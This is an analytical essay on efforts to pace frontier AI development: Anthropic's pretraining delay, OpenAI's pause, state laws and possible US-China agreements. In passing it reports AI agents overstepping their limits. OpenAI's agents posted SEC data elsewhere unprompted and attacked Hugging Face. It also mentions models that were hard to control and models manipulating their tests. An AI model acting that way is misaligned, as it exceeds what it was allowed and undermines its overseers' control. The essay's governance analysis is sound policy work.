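In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, without being told to, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI did not say what would make it confident, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its condition.

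### How China responded

China's government responded on 14 September, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, and he did not discuss the pace of development in the quoted remarks. Leicht and Singer nevertheless describe them as a rejection of slowing down.

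The state newspaper's response was harsher. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing research institute, who called the proposal an attempt "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Other Chinese analysts argued that established companies could afford testing and audits, while newcomers would struggle. They also objected to Amodei's support for chip export controls, which they saw as a way to hold China back in the name of safety.

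Chinese companies kept releasing models after Amodei's essay. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks later, on 4 November. Amodei also wants to cut off Chinese companies' supply of chips, so they have little reason to match his slowdown unless they fear their own models.

Singer thought China's position probably reflected its relations with the United States at the time and could change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own systems. The warning about frontier models in the party journal Qiushi in November fits this prediction, although it was not a promise to slow down.

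In late September, Trump met President Xi Jinping and agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The White House said the two governments would set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline falls far short of limiting the pace of AI development, but it weakens the claim that the two countries cannot cooperate on AI at all.

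### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to control in tests. Some employees thought better safeguards would solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

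Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done so by delaying its next model's *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Pretraining would start in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic now required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not going well enough by January.

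Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but the model can still help with safety work. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's argument that even a short wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. For the law, Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

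Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. It had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could test the model further.

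Some of this had already happened by early December, and some was still a promise:

| Measure | Done | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They have begun work | Continuing access |
| Pretraining | Anthropic skipped the planned November start | No start before January, and a longer delay if needed |
| Waiting period | Adopted as a policy | 14 days after each new frontier model |
| Staff | Dozens moved to safety work | More than 100 others to follow |
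| Releases | General release of new frontier models paused | No new general release until filters against misuse improve |

According to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them without breaking a promise, much as it could revise its scaling policy. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

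The delay may also be related to the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that METR found the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. Under the July policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one sign of a "highly capable" model, which can trigger a duty to delay. However, METR may have measured progress differently from the policy, and the duty would also require strong evidence about competitors. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, but if the company was near the threshold, the delay came at about the point where the policy might have begun to apply.

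### What OpenAI said the same day

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* begins by arguing for continued development, calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and describing a growing national stake in having the most capable systems. But Altman and Brockman also wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. They reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond human understanding.

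They also wanted companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each new capability threshold. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. It contains no exception for China, so on its face OpenAI would hold back even if a rival state did not. But the company would decide for itself whether building a particular system meant giving up human control.

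OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of what models gain by reasoning step by step, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. According to the report, OpenAI's plan was less detailed than Anthropic's and gave the government no role.

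OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It paused after a series of incidents, while Anthropic's delay did not follow any such incidents. A company that stops after an accident may be protecting itself from lawsuits and regulators, so Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of willingness to hold back. But OpenAI's pause covered both training and evaluation of its strongest models, while Anthropic postponed only one stage of training.

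### How much of a lead the plan needs

Amodei still thinks a halt is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, that promise applies even if a rival state is close, but it depends entirely on the company's own belief.

He argues that the United States can slow down and still stay ahead, because export controls on chips would extend its lead by slowing China, and a moderate slowdown at home would use up part of that gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

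The November essay puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay uses between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. Raschka measured a lead of 93 days among public models, and the delay uses almost half of that. These fractions are upper limits, because Anthropic's other research continues and because Chinese companies have less to copy when the leader slows down.

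The extra one- or two-year slowdown that Amodei wanted in September would last longer than this lead. In the May paper, Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government closed loopholes in the chip controls and deterred distillation, according to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026). That lead would be just long enough. Without a much larger lead or an agreement with China, Amodei's plan can allow months of extra safety work but not years.

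The value of the lead is also disputed. The May paper claims that a regime could turn new AI capabilities into military power "in weeks, not years". ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took far longer to change the balance of power. Bauschard similarly asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. If these doubts are justified, America would risk little by giving up a few months of its lead, and Amodei could slow down more than he proposes.

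Anthropic wanted the six-week November delay partly to protect its model weights, which anyone who fears Chinese theft has reason to do anyway. The delay is therefore an easier test of safety commitments than one that serves only to prevent accidents.

### A gift to China, a grab for the market or too little?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win at AI either by making the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so rules that require a responsible owner would discourage American companies from competing with Chinese ones such as Alibaba, whose Qwen models are already far ahead in downloads.

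This is a fair warning about how to write the rules. But the legislation Amodei outlined in November would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare open-weight developers further back. The claim about superintelligence depends on how much time America would lose, and the AI Futures Project has tried to estimate that. Lifland gives these median delays from its model, all highly uncertain:

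| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures assume that developers apply the wait to each successive model as AI improves itself. In the same forecasting model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If these estimates are right, Anthropic has given China almost no advantage.

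For the same reason, the delay itself has added very little safety. It is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks would probably require an international agreement. The estimate of two or three days does not count what Anthropic's staff achieve during the delay. Six weeks of security work by an extra hundred people could add more safety than that estimate implies.

The charge that Anthropic wanted to protect its market position was stronger in September than it is now. Global Times noted that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public, and that the company had not slowed its own work. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Anthropic has since postponed a training run, which a company interested only in hampering competitors would not do.

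But the commercial pressure on Anthropic had eased by then. It announced the delay less than two weeks after selling its shares, when it had plenty of money, and its share price rose by about 8% in early trading that day. Anthropic's lobbying is also harder to reconcile with its essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that a draft bill the company had promoted would have narrowed the government's power to intervene in AI development and limited what states could do.

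Amodei's broader strategy is to keep Anthropic near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz doubts this strategy because rivals copy the speed as well as the safety practices, which he argues is not worth it if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

### What would show in January whether it held

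Anthropic could start pretraining on 1 January and meet the literal terms of its promise even if it has not met the higher standard it gave as the reason for waiting. Amodei did not name a measurable target when he announced the delay, and Anthropic will judge its own progress. The embedded evaluators could address this by reporting what the standard was and whether the company had reached it.

A reader on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case the delay would have involved no sacrifice. Records of how the company used its computing power in November and December would show whether that happened.

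| What happens in January | What follows |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts, and evaluators confirm that Anthropic met the standard | It kept the promise, at a cost if the delay was real |
| The safety work falls short, and Anthropic waits longer | It kept the harder part of the promise |
| The safety work falls short, and pretraining starts anyway | It broke the promise |
| Pretraining starts, and nobody outside learns what the standard was | Outsiders cannot tell |

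The best evidence about the effect of believing that China is close would be Anthropic's response to a strong Chinese model. A Chinese company might, for example, release a model as strong as Anthropic's best one in December, while Anthropic's security work was unfinished. If Anthropic still waited to start its training run, its commitment would have survived the pressure that advocates of racing consider decisive. If it started early and cited China, the belief would be the likely cause. A similar reversal after an OpenAI release would suggest ordinary competition instead. If no rival does anything alarming before the training run begins, Anthropic could keep its promise without having faced that pressure.

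## Which kinds of commitment have held

Anthropic could easily escape its promise about the January training run, since it made the promise alone and would pay no penalty for starting early. Other commitments had different designs, and five features matter most for whether a promise can survive a race:

- *Dependence on rivals*: whether a rival's progress or conduct can end the promise.
- *Visibility*: whether outsiders could detect a breach.
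- *Release*: who can free the maker from the promise.
- *Cost of a breach*: what the maker would lose by breaking it.
- *Cost of keeping it*: what the maker gives up by doing as it promised.

| Commitment | Depends on rivals? | Visible breach? | Who can release the maker | Cost of a breach | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's plan for fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Each laboratory | Little | Credit and funding | Collapsed within weeks |
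| Breit's plan for fission secrecy, 1940 | No | Yes | Breit's committee | Editors refuse the paper | Delayed credit | Held |
| Bethe's refusal of the hydrogen bomb, 1950 | No | Yes | Bethe | Little | A say in the project | Given up within a year |
| American ban on its own biological weapons, 1969 | No | Hardly | The president | Diplomatic embarrassment | Little | Held |
| Soviet promise in the Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | Hardly | The Soviet government | Little while hidden | A programme it wanted | Broken from the start |
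| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Mostly | Each government | Rivals resume testing | New weapon designs | Ended after almost three years |
| Test ban treaty, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Each government, with three months' notice | Rivals may resume | Moderate, since underground tests continued | Held, with small lapses |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | No | Partly | Google | Protests by staff | Military contracts | Withdrawn after almost seven years |
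| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Very little at first | Partly | Anthropic's board | Trust | Its place at the frontier | Rewritten before it bound |
| Anthropic's two use restrictions, 2025–26 | No | Partly | Anthropic | Trust and perhaps staff | Government business | Kept at a cost |

Six of the ten commitments did not hold, and five of those six were abandoned openly. Joliot's team published in *Nature*, Bethe went back to Los Alamos, the Soviet government announced new tests, and Google and Anthropic posted their new policies online. Only the Soviet biological weapons programme relied on hiding the breach, so better inspection would have exposed one failure at most. In the other five cases, those who had made the commitment decided it no longer applied.

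Being free to abandon a commitment doesn't make failure certain. An American president could have revived biological weapons, and Anthropic could have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The sacrifice a commitment required better distinguishes those that held from those that failed. None of the four that held required its maker to fall behind in a technology it considered decisive. Anthropic's use restrictions were expensive, but they did not slow its research.

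Ten cases can't establish a rule, and these ten are in the table because they are famous. Historians write about promises that collapse dramatically or survive unexpectedly, so the table leaves out the many that people quietly kept or forgot. It also leaves out the physicists' pledge to refuse missile defence money, because nobody counted who kept it, and OpenAI's Charter, because OpenAI has never said that its condition arose. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Google's pledge lasted more than twice as long as the test moratorium, and someone who only wanted to keep Google out of weapons work until 2025 could call it a success.

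The most serious problem with the comparison is that promises are easiest to keep when they require giving up little, so a list of kept promises will be full of such promises, whatever their design. The American ban on biological weapons, for example, held for decades, but Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were nearly useless.

### Giving up the freedom to change course

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by having fewer options. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with someone else, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A seller who has seen the bet will believe the limit, because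 any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth.

The bet works because the penalty is large enough to change what the buyer prefers, the seller can see it, and the buyer cannot cancel it. If the buyer could easily cancel it, the seller would wait for the buyer to do so.

Anthropic's board could cancel the promise to pause in much the same way. A competitor deciding whether to rely on the promise therefore had to judge whether Anthropic would still want to pause when the time came, just as it would have without the promise. The promise still had some force, because Anthropic lost trust by withdrawing it, but the loss was too small to change what the company preferred.

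There is a good case for letting companies rewrite their policies. Anthropic's 2023 tests turned out to be poor measures of danger, and a policy that nobody could change would have forced the company to keep using them. But the company doesn't have to control every change alone. It could be free to tighten its rules at once but need an outsider's consent, or have to give six months' notice, before loosening them. The notice period in the 1963 treaty similarly gave the other parties time to object or prepare.

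A binding promise to pause can also backfire if it is unconditional, because a rival that knows the leader cannot resume work may use the pause to overtake it. Schelling's method allows conditional promises, so a company could bind itself just as firmly to stop if its rivals stop and to continue if they don't.

### Whether a promise should depend on rivals

A conditional promise sets out in advance what its maker will do if the rival refuses to hold back. The maker then never has to choose between losing the race and breaking its word, and nobody who relied on the promise can feel cheated when it ends. Unlike an unconditional promise, a conditional one also gives the rival a reason to hold back, because the rival gets the maker's restraint only if it shows restraint too.

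In Fernández Domingos and Han's model of a very risky race, the best strategy was conditional: start with Safe, then copy the opponent. But copying spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly concludes that another has secretly resumed training, it resumes too, which gives the other a real reason to do the same. Companies that cannot see inside each other's laboratories will often make such mistakes.

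The main objection to conditional promises is that they lapse when people are most convinced they are in a race, which is when the promises matter most. The party that made the promise also usually decides whether the condition still holds, so it can use the condition as an excuse, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 when it cited French nuclear tests to justify resuming its own.

The strength of this objection depends on whether the condition is about what rivals do or how close they are. "We will pause if our rivals pause" can bind even two companies that are exactly level, whereas "We will delay if we are ahead" lapses automatically once a rival is close. Anthropic's current scaling policy contains both kinds of condition, and its promise to delay while it has a significant lead depends on how close rivals are.

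A promise to delay only when ahead can fail to bind anyone, as in this invented example. Three companies each promise to delay dangerous training if they lead every rival by at least two months. Each knows how good its own unreleased model is but sees only its rivals' public models. Every company's best model is three months ahead of its public one, but outsiders don't know that, so each company cautiously assumes that its rivals' best models are eight months ahead of their public ones. The table measures capability in months of progress from a common starting point.

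| Company | Its public model | Its best model | Its estimate of the strongest rival | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | 13 (company B) | One month behind |
| B | 5 | 8 | 17 (company A) | Nine months behind |
| C | 3 | 6 | 17 (company A) | Eleven months behind |

Company A leads by four months, so under its promise it should delay. But all three companies believe they are behind, so none of them slows down and none breaks its promise. Company A would have delayed if it had assumed that its rivals' hidden lead was five months or less, so overestimating them by a little over two months was enough to keep the promise from taking effect.

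Better information would solve the problem in this example, but not in a closer race. If A and B were level, both would carry on even knowing everything about each other.

Reversing the burden of proof would help with the first problem. Company A could promise to delay *unless* an independent reviewer found good evidence of a rival within two months. The promise would then stay in force when the evidence was unclear. But A would sometimes wait while a rival that had hidden its progress was ahead, which is the outcome that advocates of racing fear most.

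### Laws that hold companies to their frameworks

A legislature can add a penalty and an outside enforcer, which a company's own policy lacks. Three legal instruments now do this for safety frameworks, to different degrees. Two are state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The third, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

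| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must keep | Its own published framework | A published framework on California's model | A "state-of-the-art" framework |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| May it rewrite the framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Apparently, on similar terms | Yes, but the framework must stay state of the art |
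| Enforcement so far | One public allegation, no known penalty | None, since it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Powers began on 2 August 2026, no known fine |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that violates its own framework also violates the law. It also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance and protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a violation. But the law largely lets each company decide what its framework says, including how dangerous a model must be before the company has to act.

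The rule on rewriting also lets a company act on a change before disclosing it. If a board deletes a promise to pause on 1 March and resumes training the next day, the company has until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons. The 1963 treaty, by contrast, required a government to give three months' notice before leaving. The attorney general might argue that the old text had misled the public in the meantime, but the law doesn't forbid the change itself. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Even if that promise had been in the framework covered by the law, Anthropic could have rewritten it.

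The first alleged violation was a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026). On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. A company that can decide what its promise means when it releases a model has, in effect, some power to excuse itself from that promise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

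Outsiders would struggle to find less obvious violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law lacks a systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The incident reports don't fill this gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's definitions of an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

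OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In late September the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at a conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Hugging Face attack (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). No penalty seems to have followed. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. A penalty that size is unlikely to decide whether the company delays a model.

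New York came closer to taking the decision away from companies. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required yearly independent audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In March 2026 the state removed the prohibition and the audits and cut the penalties by 90%, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. Cooley describes the remaining framework requirements as copied from California's. New York's law is still stricter than California's in that companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements.

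Of the three, only the EU code sets a minimum standard for a rewritten framework, which must still be state of the art. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give reasons for each update in a changelog and to send the unredacted text to the EU's AI Office within five business days. If a company finds a model's risks unacceptable before release, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Companies must also review their own compliance at least once a year after release, including any lapses and the reasons for them.

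The strength of this minimum standard will depend on what the AI Office accepts as state of the art. If the office came to accept whatever the leading companies do, those companies could lower the standard by weakening their policies together. Each company also still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The AI Office has stronger powers than California's attorney general. It can demand documents and commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. People who work with AI companies can also report violations through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the office is short of staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts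 38 people on its AI safety team. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, but Meta did not sign.

The belief that a rival state is close can weaken a safety law before any company breaks it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest US state bills failed while those closer to existing industry practice passed. Illinois is a partial exception, since its new law requires outside evaluations. CSIS also describes a federal government that is intent on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and wants to override state laws it considers burdensome. A federal law that did so would displace California's SB 53. SB 53 also does not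 apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so the Pentagon could perhaps free a company from part of the company's own safety framework by writing conflicting terms into the contract.

California's law may still be useful as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents it as a way for governments to learn about AI risks while companies design their own precautions. This is a reasonable first step when nobody knows which rules will work, but it leaves companies free to decide what they will do when a Chinese rival is close.

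### Agreements between rival states

California and EU laws can't stop a Chinese company that doesn't operate in either place, so advocates of restraint also want an agreement between the United States and China. The least ambitious proposals would not slow either country down. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du for the University of Technology Sydney, argues that both governments have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyberattacks before they spread through shared software and supply chains. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, proposes that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share research. The September agreement on a hotline was a step in this direction. Such promises require little of either side, so both will probably keep them, but that would be weak evidence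 that either would accept a more demanding limit.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, calls for an agreement between the two countries that would slow AI development. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. The two governments need not agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their tests, or unusual growth in computing power. If these signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

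Wagman's brakes depend on how dangerous AI has become, not on who is ahead, so they would still bind two countries that were level. The governments also wouldn't have to negotiate a permanent speed limit. But they would have to agree on when a sign of danger had appeared, and most of these signs appear first inside companies. Evaluators embedded in American companies could report them to the US government, but Beijing would have little reason to trust those reports.

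What inspectors would have to detect depends on the promise:

| Promise | What outsiders could see | What they would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Large data centres, their power use and purchases of chips | Records of what the chips were computing |
| No use of a new model for AI research during a waiting period | Almost nothing | Records of who used the model and for what |
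| A pause when a model becomes too dangerous | Almost nothing before release | The unreleased model, and permission to test it |

Large training runs are the easiest to limit because they need many chips in one or a few places. But a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one serving customers. In this respect, AI is more like biological weapons, whose laboratories can pass for civilian ones, than atmospheric nuclear tests. Better algorithms would make the problem worse by reducing the number of chips needed to cheat.

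Perfect verification is impossible, as Wagman accepts, so the aim is to make cheating detectable and costly enough that neither side thinks it worthwhile. Suppose that a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of being caught > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, inspectors need to catch more than 25% of cheats. If the state believes that a small lead in AI would let it dominate the world, *G* might be 100, and inspectors would need to catch more than 77%. So if one of the governments believes the dominance doctrine, an agreement is harder to enforce, even if the doctrine is false.

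The other way to change this calculation is to make a state lose more if it refuses or cheats. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a proposal written with Simon Goldstein, Salib (2026) argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal, giving up the throttling in exchange for pacing. Salib also argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. That counts against any plan in which the United States slows down only as far as its lead allows while using export controls to preserve that lead, because China would have to promise to stay behind.

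The threat also has to pass Schelling's test. If throttling meant tighter controls on chip exports, for example, American chipmakers would lose sales, so China may doubt that the United States would follow through, particularly after it loosened its existing controls. China would also need to believe that the throttling would end if it complied, because otherwise it would have no reason to slow down. And the United States would have to accept limits on its own companies, which President Trump has so far refused to do.
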